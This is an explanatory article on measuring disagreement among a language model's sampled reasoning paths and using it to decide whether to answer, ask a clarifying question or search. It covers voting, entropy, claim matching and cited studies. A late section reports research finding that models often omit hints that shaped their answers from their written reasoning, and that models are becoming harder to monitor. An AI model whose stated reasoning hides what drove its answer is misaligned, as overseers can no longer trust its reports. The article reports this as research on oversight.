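# Using disagreement among a language model's sampled reasoning paths to decide when to ask or search

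## What it means for sampled reasoning paths to disagree

A large language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time and chooses each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A system can run a question several times and compare the answers before it replies. If they differ, it can return the most common one, or it can treat the disagreement as a sign that information is missing and then ask the user a question or search for documents.

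In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some replies named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. Both answers are right, because each man held the office for about half the year. Borden resigned on 10 July 1920 and Meighen took office the same day, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Eleventh Ministry*, and an old official year book on Statistics Canada's website gives the same date.

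### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Sampling means picking the token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding instead always picks the most probable token, so it produces much the same text every time.

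A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the sampling is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after the words "the prime minister was" a model gives "Borden" a probability of 0.6 and "Meighen" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Borden" approaches one. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the temperature as well as the question, so scores taken at different temperatures cannot be compared directly.

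Some providers no longer let developers set the temperature on certain models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores any temperature setting, and the developer-forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces an error message in which OpenAI's interface rejects a value of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. Developers can still send the same question ten times, but they can no longer choose how varied the replies will be.

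The model usually samples more than a bare name. Models solve many problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In 2022 researchers had to elicit it with worked examples in the prompt. Now it is often built in. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list "always-on adaptive thinking" as a feature of Claude Fable 5.2. A reasoning path is one sampled run of such reasoning, including the final answer.

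### Majority voting

The standard way to combine several paths comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 paths per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one of their examples, greedy decoding gives Albany, Georgia, as the most populous Albany in the United States, while sampled paths include a comparison with Albany, New York, and reach the correct answer. They called the method self-consistency, but others have since used the name more broadly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for agreement between a model's answers to different but related questions, so "majority vote" is less ambiguous.

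Voting works because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time. If its errors scatter over many different answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes. The guide overstates the case when it adds that accuracy always rises with the number of paths. If 40% of this model's paths reached the same wrong answer, sampling more paths would only make that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies this failure on hard science problems.

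Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Voting still helped. On those problems, going from one sample to eight achieved about a quarter of the remaining possible gain in accuracy, with reasoning on or off. Gains look small on strong models partly because they have little room to improve. When Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, had a second model pick the most consistent answer from 15 paths of Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on the same 500 problems rose from 98% to 99.6%. Loo judges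 this gain too small to justify using about 15 times the tokens, though it did remove most of the remaining errors.

Wang and colleagues remarked in passing that the share of paths behind the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, and they proposed reading low agreement as a sign of low confidence. For deciding when to ask or search, this is more useful than their main finding. Althoubi's result weakens the case for reading high agreement as a sign of high confidence, because matching answers may all repeat the same mistake.

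### Putting numbers on a split

Suppose that ten paths on the Canadian question end with six answers of "Borden" and four of "Meighen". (The split is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic.) The agreement rate is the share of paths that reach the most common answer, here 6/10 or 0.6. The answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread. With p as the share of paths behind each distinct answer, it is

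H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

Entropy is zero when all ten answers match and one bit when they split evenly between two answers. Unlike the agreement rate, it also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If six paths said "Borden" and the other four each named a different person, the agreement rate would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. Both measures make sense only if "Borden" and "Sir Robert Borden" count as one answer. Semantic entropy, a variant for free-form text, groups answers by meaning before counting them.

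To act on a score, a system needs a trigger, usually a threshold. Nan and colleagues drew ten answers per question and examined the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89. The 6–4 split exceeds that threshold, but a 7–3 split, at 0.881, falls just below it. With only ten samples, chance can decide which side of the threshold a question falls on. If the model's underlying chance of answering "Borden" is 0.6, a new set of ten paths will cross the threshold only about 56% of the time, and "Meighen" will win a majority in about one set out of six.

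### What a system can do with the split

The simplest system returns only "Borden". A student who wants to know who was prime minister when a letter was written in October 1920 then gets the wrong name, without a handover date that would reveal the mistake. The student also can't distinguish this reply from one on which all ten paths agreed. Su and Cardie (2026) write in *Knowing but Not Showing* that a single best guess rests on hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and that errors in those assumptions carry over into later decisions.

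Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, give a sense of how often a model's answer is correct on some reading of a question but doesn't help the user, who meant another. They used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries for which annotators wrote out the possible readings and the answer to each. In their selection, 58.5% of the questions had more than one reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer that was correct on at least one reading 75.6% of the time, but only 59.1% of the time when they picked one reading at random to stand for what the user meant.

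A system can also state both answers: Borden until 10 July, Meighen from then on. This works very well here because it adds only one clause and asks nothing of the user. Without the dates, the user would still have to work out which answer applies. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, found that models, including advanced reasoning models, struggle to describe the spread of their own answers unaided, but that sampling answers first and then summarising them gives a faithful account. Stating every answer becomes less practical as the number of readings grows. In Su and Cardie's sample from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous questions yielded 2,460 narrower ones, an average of more than four each.

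The remaining choices are to abstain, to ask or to search. Abstaining would be a waste here, since the paths together contain everything a good reply needs. A clarifying question might be "Do you mean before or after 10 July?" A search, or retrieval, would fetch documents on Canadian prime ministers and add them to the model's input before it answers again. Baan and colleagues gave models ten of their own sampled answers along with rules for choosing. A model should ask the user a question if the answers address different readings, abstain if they contradict each other on the facts, and reply directly if they largely agree. Baan and colleagues note that a model could search instead of abstaining. The models became more accurate on the questions they did answer, but they still had trouble telling when to ask from when to abstain.

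Models mostly do none of this on their own. Su and Cardie tested ten, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that more than 95% of replies typically contained an answer. Even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Yet when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. These models are old now, and the exact rates may have changed. Still, that models often fail to act on ambiguities they can recognise is a good reason to build the trigger outside the model.

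### Ambiguity and knowledge gaps

Whether to ask or search depends on where the missing information is. A question is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings or several correct answers. In the Canadian case, only the user knows which part of 1920 they have in mind. A search would turn up the handover and so reveal the two readings, but it could not show which one the user meant.

Paths can also disagree because of a knowledge gap, where the question is clear but the model lacks a fact or misapplies it. Nan and colleagues asked a model which sequence of energy transformations occurs when someone turns on a battery-operated flashlight. Five paths began with electrical energy and five, correctly, with chemical energy, which is what a battery stores. The user presumably asked because they did not know the answer, so asking them would not help, but any physics textbook would resolve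 the disagreement. This split has an entropy of 1 bit, almost the same as the 0.971 bits of the Canadian example, so deciding whether to ask or search requires reading the paths as well as computing the score.

The remedies work roughly as the distinction predicts. When Nan and colleagues clarified questions from AmbigQA, the entropy of Llama 3 8B's answers fell by 37% where they had diagnosed ambiguity and by 24% where they had diagnosed a knowledge gap. The difference is modest, perhaps because a model wrote the clarifications and, having been instructed to ground them in real-world facts, may have included some of the missing knowledge. Searching for the missing fact had a larger effect in the best case. On difficult physics questions where GPT-4o's answers had disagreed, a retrieved passage raised its accuracy from 30% to 72%. With the same kind of help, Llama 3 8B improved only from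 28% to 35%.

Part of the shortfall has a third cause. A model can have every fact it needs and still get the calculation wrong, which neither asking nor searching will fix. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which the right response is to search when documents are missing, ask a question when the query is ambiguous, and reason further when the model's ability is limited. The best of six models matched cause to remedy 55% of the time. The most common mistake was to treat the query as ambiguous. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous queries but only 19% of the cases with missing documents. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, the only document available is about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London.

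A model's samples can also agree when the question is ambiguous. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, separate world ambiguity, the set of all correct answers to a question, from model ambiguity, the part of that set that a particular model can produce. A model whose training data never mentioned Meighen would answer "Borden" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero, but the question would be just as ambiguous. They also require a clarified question to have a single answer, which must be one of the correct answers to the original question. "Who was prime minister of Canada in March 1920?" meets both requirements. "Who was prime minister in the summer of 1920?" still has two answers, and the answer to "Who was prime minister in 1925?" is not a correct answer to the original question.

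### Testing whether the score means anything

Researchers judge a disagreement score mainly by two properties. One is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If the agreement rate serves as the confidence, a well-calibrated system is right on 60% of the questions where the rate is 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting questions into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. A perfect ECE is 0. Suppose a system gets seven of ten questions right where the agreement rate is 0.9, and five of ten right where it is 0.6. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

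A trigger needs more than a low ECE. A system that reports 0.7 on every question and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero, but its score doesn't help decide which questions to look into. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. For example, treat correct answers as the positive cases, and suppose three correct answers have agreement rates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, while two wrong ones have rates of 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher rate in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

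On GSM8K, Nan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.054 and an AUROC of 0.891 for the agreement rate of Llama 3 8B. The same model did worse on Natural Questions, the collection of search queries from which AmbigQA derives, at 0.140 and 0.745. Factual recall differs from arithmetic in many ways, but ambiguity may well be part of the reason, because both measures require marking every answer right or wrong. If the marking scheme accepts either Borden or Meighen, the Canadian question counts as a correct answer given with a confidence of only 0.6, and the disagreement looks like a fault in the score. For a trigger that decides when to ask the user, however, the low score is useful because the question needs clarifying. A test of that trigger should count questions that need clarifying as the positive cases, whether or not the model's first answer was acceptable.

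## How systems detect disagreement and find the fact behind it

An entropy of 0.97 bits is enough to flag the Canadian question, but it doesn't identify the handover in July 1920, which a useful clarifying question has to mention. A system therefore also needs to find the claim that separates one set of answers from the other. The simplest methods only check which final answers really differ. More detailed methods compare the reasoning paths claim by claim, or have a second model read them and explain why the answers differ.

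### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers that agree rarely match word for word. Suppose three of ten paths on the Canadian question end with "Robert Borden", two with "Sir Robert Borden", one with "It was Borden", two with "Arthur Meighen" and two with "Meighen". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.25 bits, more than twice the entropy of the 6–4 split between Borden and Meighen.

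Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping the answers first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The first answer starts a group. A language model then compares each later answer with one member of every existing group and judges, given the question, whether each entails the other. The answer joins a group if it passes this test and starts a new one if it matches none. In the example, this produces a group of six for Borden and a group of four for Meighen, so the entropy falls to 0.971 bits. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the software can weight each group by its members' total probability, but simple counting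 worked about as well.

The two-way test can treat a more detailed answer as a disagreement. "Borden until 10 July, then Meighen" entails both of the shorter answers, but neither of them entails it, so it forms a third group. If this better answer had replaced one of the six Borden answers, the entropy would have risen to 1.36 bits, making the model look less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar case in Llama 2's answers about when BSkyB's digital service launched. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

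Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now several generations old. Even with newer models, semantic entropy misses any error that a model makes every time and, like plain answer entropy, does not distinguish ambiguity from a knowledge gap.

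For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues scored each fact separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions to which each claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might discuss something else, such as the person's family instead of their profession. The scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly. A system could also send the questions for doubtful claims to a search engine, a use that Farquhar and colleagues mention but did not test. *CLAIM* (2026), which describes a system that asks the user, also groups answers by meaning first, but draws them from several models.

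### Matching claims across paths

Reasoning paths that end in different answers often share most of their steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, built DDRG (Disagreement-Driven Verification Guided by Reasoning Graphs) to find the steps that differ. In one of their examples, a school arithmetic problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. The task is to find how many return when all the bees still outside come back. Three sampled paths gave 90, 15 and 75. The correct answer is 75, but because there was no majority, the voting rule selected the first answer, 90.

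DDRG first turns each path into a graph. Each node is an exact quotation from the path, and each link shows that one claim supports another. The model that wrote the paths then matches claims about the same quantity, entity or relation, and lists the pairs that conflict. In the bee problem, one path adds 30 and 60 without subtracting the 15 bees that had already returned, while another computes (30 − 15) + 60. For each conflict, the model also writes a narrow "probe question" whose answer would settle it. Here the question would be how many bees are still outside.

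A larger model, the verifier, checks up to three of these conflicts. It receives the problem, the two claims, some context and the probe question, but not the vote or the paths' final answers. It must work out the disputed fact itself before comparing the claims with it. It can accept either claim, reject both, label them equivalent or return "unknown". If it rejects a claim that supports the majority answer and accepts the competing claim from a path with a different answer, the original model rewrites its solution once. Otherwise, the system keeps the majority answer.

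DDRG was only slightly more accurate than majority voting. On 4,868 questions from five sets covering medicine, arithmetic and logic, average accuracy rose from 72.09% to 72.74% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 66.17% to 66.58% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, DDRG corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report gains of 8.65 and 15.83 percentage points, but these are relative to answering without written reasoning, and majority voting alone accounts for 8.00 and 15.41 points. Some of the remaining gain may come from the verifier, which has about four times as many parameters as the models it corrects. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurately the verifier would answer the questions on its own.

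It is also unclear whether the graphs help. On a subset of 160 questions, plain voting got 116 right, the full system got 118, a version without graphs got 117, and a version that ignored whether the refuted claim supported the majority answer got 119. These differences are too small to show that any version is better.

DDRG fixed 63 of Qwen's 1,306 voting errors. It fixed 60 of the 442 in which at least one of the three paths was correct, but only three of the 864 in which none was. The published accuracy figures also imply that in 561 of the 1,306 errors, about 43%, all three paths agreed on the same wrong answer. For Llama, the corresponding figure is 432 of 1,536, or 28%. A method that starts from disagreement cannot find these errors.

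### Debating only the first conflict

In *Where Reasoning Diverges*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to multi-hop questions, in which each step depends on the one before. Three copies of the same model each answer the question at a different temperature, and software splits each reasoning path into an ordered list of single claims. If the answers differ, the model finds the earliest conflict. The three copies then debate only the steps leading up to it, usually for one round, and the model proposes a replacement claim with supporting quotations. The system accepts the claim only if it still addresses the question and every quotation appears word for word in the supplied documents. The copies then continue from the accepted claim, and the process repeats if they disagree again. If the system rejects the claim, it returns the majority answer.

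One of their questions asks for the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. All three paths correctly traced the line from the 2nd Earl to his father, the 1st Earl, and then to Sir Arthur Gore, 2nd Baronet. Two of them continued two generations further, to the 1st Baronet, so the majority answer was wrong. After one round of debate, all three named the 2nd Baronet. Resolving the dispute required no new information because every path already had the necessary facts. The final answers alone would not have shown this, and a system that searched whenever answers differed would have fetched documents unnecessarily.

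Gao and colleagues tested ten models on four question sets, using a language model to mark the answers. Their method scored 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the best of five alternatives for each model, and 1.75 to 10.3 points higher than a majority vote over three paths. These gains are much larger than DDRG's, perhaps partly because the copies could check their claims against the documents. On questions where the final check had rejected at least one proposal, accuracy was 56.0% with the check and 48.4% when the system accepted every proposal, so returning the majority answer was safer than trusting a debate with no supporting quotation. All ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers switched off thinking mode in those that had it, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length by default.

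Another of their successes involves a question that seems unclear: "Hayden is a singer-songwriter from Canada; where do Buck-Tick hail from?" Two paths answered "Japan", and one answered "Fujioka, Gunma", the town where the band formed. The reference answer is the town, and after a round of debate all three paths gave it. But the first half of the question names a country, so "Japan" is at least as natural a reply. The method found that the paths disagreed about whether the question wanted a country or a town, but it settled this by debate when only the person asking could know. Answering "Fujioka, Gunma, Japan" would have covered both readings with one more word.

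Both systems settle disputes internally. DDRG's verifier may use only the text of the question, and if that does not settle the point, it returns "unknown" and the majority answer stands. Gao and colleagues supply all the documents in advance, and also fall back on the vote when the documents contain no supporting quotation. These are the cases in which a user or a search engine could help most. The parts of a system that consults them already exist, since a probe question is close to a search query or a clarifying question, but no study appears to have sent a dispute found by matching claims to a user or a search engine.

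The closest user-facing work is *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which describes a tool that marks uncertain sentences in a single reasoning path, such as "Wait, what is the user's budget?", so that the user can clarify them. The tool depends on the model writing down its doubts, so it has nothing to mark in a path that confidently names Borden. Only comparing that path with another would reveal the problem.

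### Having a second model explain the split

On the search side, Nan and colleagues came closer by having a second model read all the answers and name what was missing. They started from repeated sampling because it predicted errors better than two scores that take less computation. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, the agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.694 for a score computed from token probabilities and 0.636 for the model's stated confidence. The advantage over stated confidence was much smaller for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, at 0.693 to 0.641. The comparison looks unreliable on a set of harder mathematics problems, where the published figures for stated confidence are identical to three decimal places for Llama and GPT-4o, which suggests a copying error.

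Their procedure has these steps:

1. Sample ten answers and keep the question only if their entropy exceeds 0.89.
2. Show the question and answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, and ask why the answers vary. It can blame an unclear question, a lack of knowledge or both.
3. If knowledge is missing, ask the second model to list the main differences between the answers and name one precise concept that would resolve them.
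4. Search the web for that concept, put a short passage about it before the question, and sample ten new answers.

The prompts attribute the answers to a fictional character called Tom, because Nan and colleagues expected a model to judge someone else's answers more reliably than its own. For a question about who played Tony in the British sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, Llama's ten answers named five different actors. The second model concluded that the question did not specify which Tony and that "Tom" did not know the show well, so the question received the label "both".

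The 0.89 threshold makes sense only with base-2 logarithms. Nan and colleagues do not specify the base, but their printed examples use base 2. One question with answers split 4–3–2–1 has a score of 1.847, whereas natural logarithms would give 1.28. Many programming languages use natural logarithms by default, as do Farquhar and colleagues. In those units, even a 5–5 split scores only 0.69, so a developer who kept the 0.89 threshold would never flag a question with only two competing answers. The equivalent threshold is about 0.62.

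Nan and colleagues tested the labels on AmbigQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They had a model rewrite each flagged question more clearly, then sampled ten new answers. If the labels are right, entropy should fall most for the questions labelled ambiguous. The table gives the percentage fall in average entropy for each label.

| Question set | Model answering | Model diagnosing | Ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
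|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | o1-mini | 37.1 | 28.1 | 24.3 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | 42.1 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | o1-mini | 67.1 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | 27.7 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 46.7 |

The order is the same in every row, even when Llama diagnosed its own answers, so the labels seem to carry some information. No one has established the true cause of each split, so the share of correct labels is unknown. Nan and colleagues considered having people label the questions but decided it would be subjective and would not scale.

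Clarification also halved Llama's entropy on OpenBookQA questions labelled as having a knowledge gap, where it wasn't expected to help. Facts that the rewriting model added may explain some of this drop, and selection may explain another part. Questions were chosen for the test because their first ten answers were unusually scattered, so a second ten would tend to be less scattered even if the wording stayed the same. Nan and colleagues don't report resampling answers to the original wording, so the size of this effect is unknown.

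After clarification, the average entropy of Llama's answers to AmbigQA questions labelled ambiguous fell from 1.87 to 1.18 bits, which is still above the threshold. A system that applied the same trigger again after the user's reply would often ask another question.

### Whether naming the gap helps a search

Nan and colleagues tested the search step on physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. They also ran a version without the web, in which o1-mini itself wrote the passage about the missing concept. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the high-entropy questions before and after the model received the passage.

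| Subject | Model answering | Passage from the web | Passage by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Llama 3 8B | 28.3 → 34.8 | 28.3 → 35.6 |
| Physics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.4 → 43.5 | 37.6 → 43.3 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 29.6 → 72.2 | 35.7 → 50.0 |
| Physics | o1-mini | 50.0 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Chemistry | Llama 3 8B | 30.8 → 35.9 | 30.7 → 34.6 |
| Chemistry | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7 → 50.0 | 39.7 → 40.7 |
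| Chemistry | GPT-4o | 37.0 → 74.1 | 34.9 → 35.3 |
| Chemistry | o1-mini | 52.2 → 56.5 | not tested |

Accuracy rose in every case. In law, where Nan and colleagues tested only the passages written by o1-mini, it rose by four to five points. GPT-4o's gains from web passages are by far the largest, but most of them disappear in the right-hand column, even though the method of naming the gap was the same. The content of the web passages must therefore have mattered a lot, and it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed.

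Nan and colleagues did not include a control that searched for the question itself or its general topic. Their experiment therefore shows that adding a web passage helped on uncertain questions, but not that basing the query on the disagreement made it better. They also tested searching and clarifying on different question sets, and no experiment searched for answers to questions labelled ambiguous, so there is no direct evidence that following the label works better than ignoring it.

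The samples also seem to have been small. Nan and colleagues don't give the number of uncertain questions, but the percentages for GPT-4o in physics fit 16 and 39 correct answers out of 54, and those for o1-mini in chemistry fit 12 and 13 out of 23. GPT-4o's starting accuracy in physics also differs by six points between the two columns. A gain of 43 points is too large to be chance, but several of the smaller gains could be.

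Nan and colleagues checked 40 of the questions by hand and found that 23 answers were still wrong after the model had received a passage, usually because of faulty logic or arithmetic. One question was to find the pH of a mixture of 50 ml of 0.0025 M hydrobromic acid and 50 ml of 0.0023 M potassium hydroxide. The acid left over is 0.01 millimoles in 100 ml, a concentration of 0.0001 M, so the pH is 4. None of the first ten answers was 4. The second model's label for the gap was "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions", and the search returned a step-by-step guide. None of the next ten answers was 4 either, but the number of paths that answered 2 rose from four to six, and the entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.57 bits. The model had only become more consistent in its mistake, but this counts as an improvement by the measure that Nan and colleagues used to test their labels.

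Even when the new answers are correct, it can be unclear whether the system correctly identified why the paths disagreed. When a model was asked for the distance to the Andromeda Galaxy, five paths gave 2.1 million light-years, three gave the correct 2.5 million, and two gave 1.7 million. Several of the wrong paths mentioned that modern measurements give about 2.5 million, so the model had the fact it needed, and its answers varied between current and historical estimates. The second model labeled the gap "Astronomical Distance Measurement Techniques", and the resulting passage describes seven techniques without giving Andromeda's distance. All ten new answers were still correct, so something in the passage helped even though it didn't supply a missing fact.

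### When the written steps are not the real reasons

The new answers on Andromeda also raise a problem for every method that reads reasoning paths. Five of the ten contain the claim that the distance follows from the galaxy's redshift and Hubble's law, which relates a distant galaxy's speed of recession to its distance. But Andromeda is moving towards us, a fact that appears in two of the earlier paths, so the law cannot give its distance. The model presumably recalled the figure and added a derivation that the passage suggested. A system that matched claims would find that five paths agree on a false step, and would have no reason to check it because the answer was right.

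Written steps can also contradict the answer they lead to. In the acid problem, one path calculates a pH of 2 and then selects the option for 11. Nan and colleagues shortened the printed answers, so the full versions may contain some explanation. In controlled experiments where researchers gave models hints about the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, according to FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*. Both models are old, but the result shows that written steps can omit something that influenced the answer. If a hint swayed some paths and not others, a system that compares their written claims could attribute the split to an unrelated fact.

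Some splits may have no fact behind them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. That order can change with the other requests the server is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The first place where two paths differ may therefore be an accident of wording. The second model's prompt makes this hard to notice because it offers an unclear question, a lack of knowledge or both as explanations, but not chance.

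Whether a disputed claim produced the answer matters more for some uses than for others. DDRG's verifier checks a claim against the question, so it can identify a false claim about the number of bees even if that claim didn't produce the answer. The link matters more when disagreement triggers a search, because the trigger assumes that supplying the disputed fact will change the outcome. The best test of this assumption is to supply the fact and see whether the answers become correct. To show that the system had found the right fact, researchers would also have to supply other relevant facts and find that they helped less.

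Newer models may leave less written reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning on hard problems. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

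Most of the questions in the experiments above are much easier than that. A model with this ability could answer them without relying on written reasoning, and its paths might contain only a conclusion and a brief justification. Semantic entropy would still work, because it needs only the answers. DDRG and the localized debate would have few claims to match, and a second model asked to explain the split would have to guess the cause from the answers alone.

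## What can be proved about agreement and error

A system that has only final answers needs enough of them to represent the model's distribution of answers, and their spread must be related to whether they are correct. Probability theory shows how far a small sample of paths can differ from that distribution. The relation between spread and correctness is harder to establish, and it holds only when a question has one correct answer.

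### Sampling error

If an answer has probability u, the chance that t independent paths all miss it is (1 − u)^t. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide when a system may stop sampling. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Five paths all miss the second answer 33% of the time, and ten all miss it 11% of the time. In those cases the system records perfect agreement and an entropy of zero. Even after ten matching answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the combined probability of all other answers is 0.26.

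The agreement rate also varies from sample to sample. If p is the share of paths that would reach the leading answer in the long run, the share among n paths has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 0.7 and ten paths, this is 0.14, so observed rates of 0.6 and 0.8 are both common. Halving the standard error takes four times as many paths.

This noise causes wrong decisions when the system applies a threshold. Suppose the system samples ten paths and asks the user whenever fewer than seven agree, on a question with only two competing answers. If the true rate of the more common answer is 0.7, the system asks 34% of the time. If the true rate is 0.8, it still asks 12% of the time. The system can therefore ask one user a question and not ask another who typed the same words. Tuning the threshold to two decimal places gains nothing with only ten paths.

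Entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average. When a model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the true entropy is 0.971 bits, but the average over sets of ten paths is 0.894, barely above the 0.89 threshold that Nan and colleagues used. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found the same shortfall in semantic entropy when they compared small samples with sets of 100 in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

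Ecologists have long faced this difficulty in estimating how many species a survey has missed, and their corrections also apply to sampled answers. The simplest uses the share of paths whose answer appeared exactly once to estimate what *SENECA* (2026) calls the missing mass, the probability that the next path will give a new answer. If six of ten paths give "Borden" and the other four each give a different name, the estimate is 0.4. For a 6–4 split between Borden and Meighen, it is zero. McCabe and colleagues built a correction partly on this idea. On a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error in estimating the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 1.68 to 0.80.

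### Errors that all paths share

More paths cure these problems but not the more serious one. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two exactly. They treat the share of paths behind an answer as the system's confidence in it, and measure the squared gap between that share and the truth, c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On average the gap is

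p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)².

If 90% of a model's paths reach the same wrong answer, then with ten paths the sampling term is 0.009 and the other term is 0.81. With a thousand paths, the sampling term shrinks to 0.00009, but the other term is still 0.81. Sampling more paths gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces this answer, but doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

All the paths come from the same weights, training data and prompt. If the training data contained the wrong date for a handover, every path is likely to repeat it, because sampling only chooses among continuations to which the model already assigns high probability. In the extreme case, every sample makes the same mistake, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. Althoubi found that reasoning makes matching mistakes more common.

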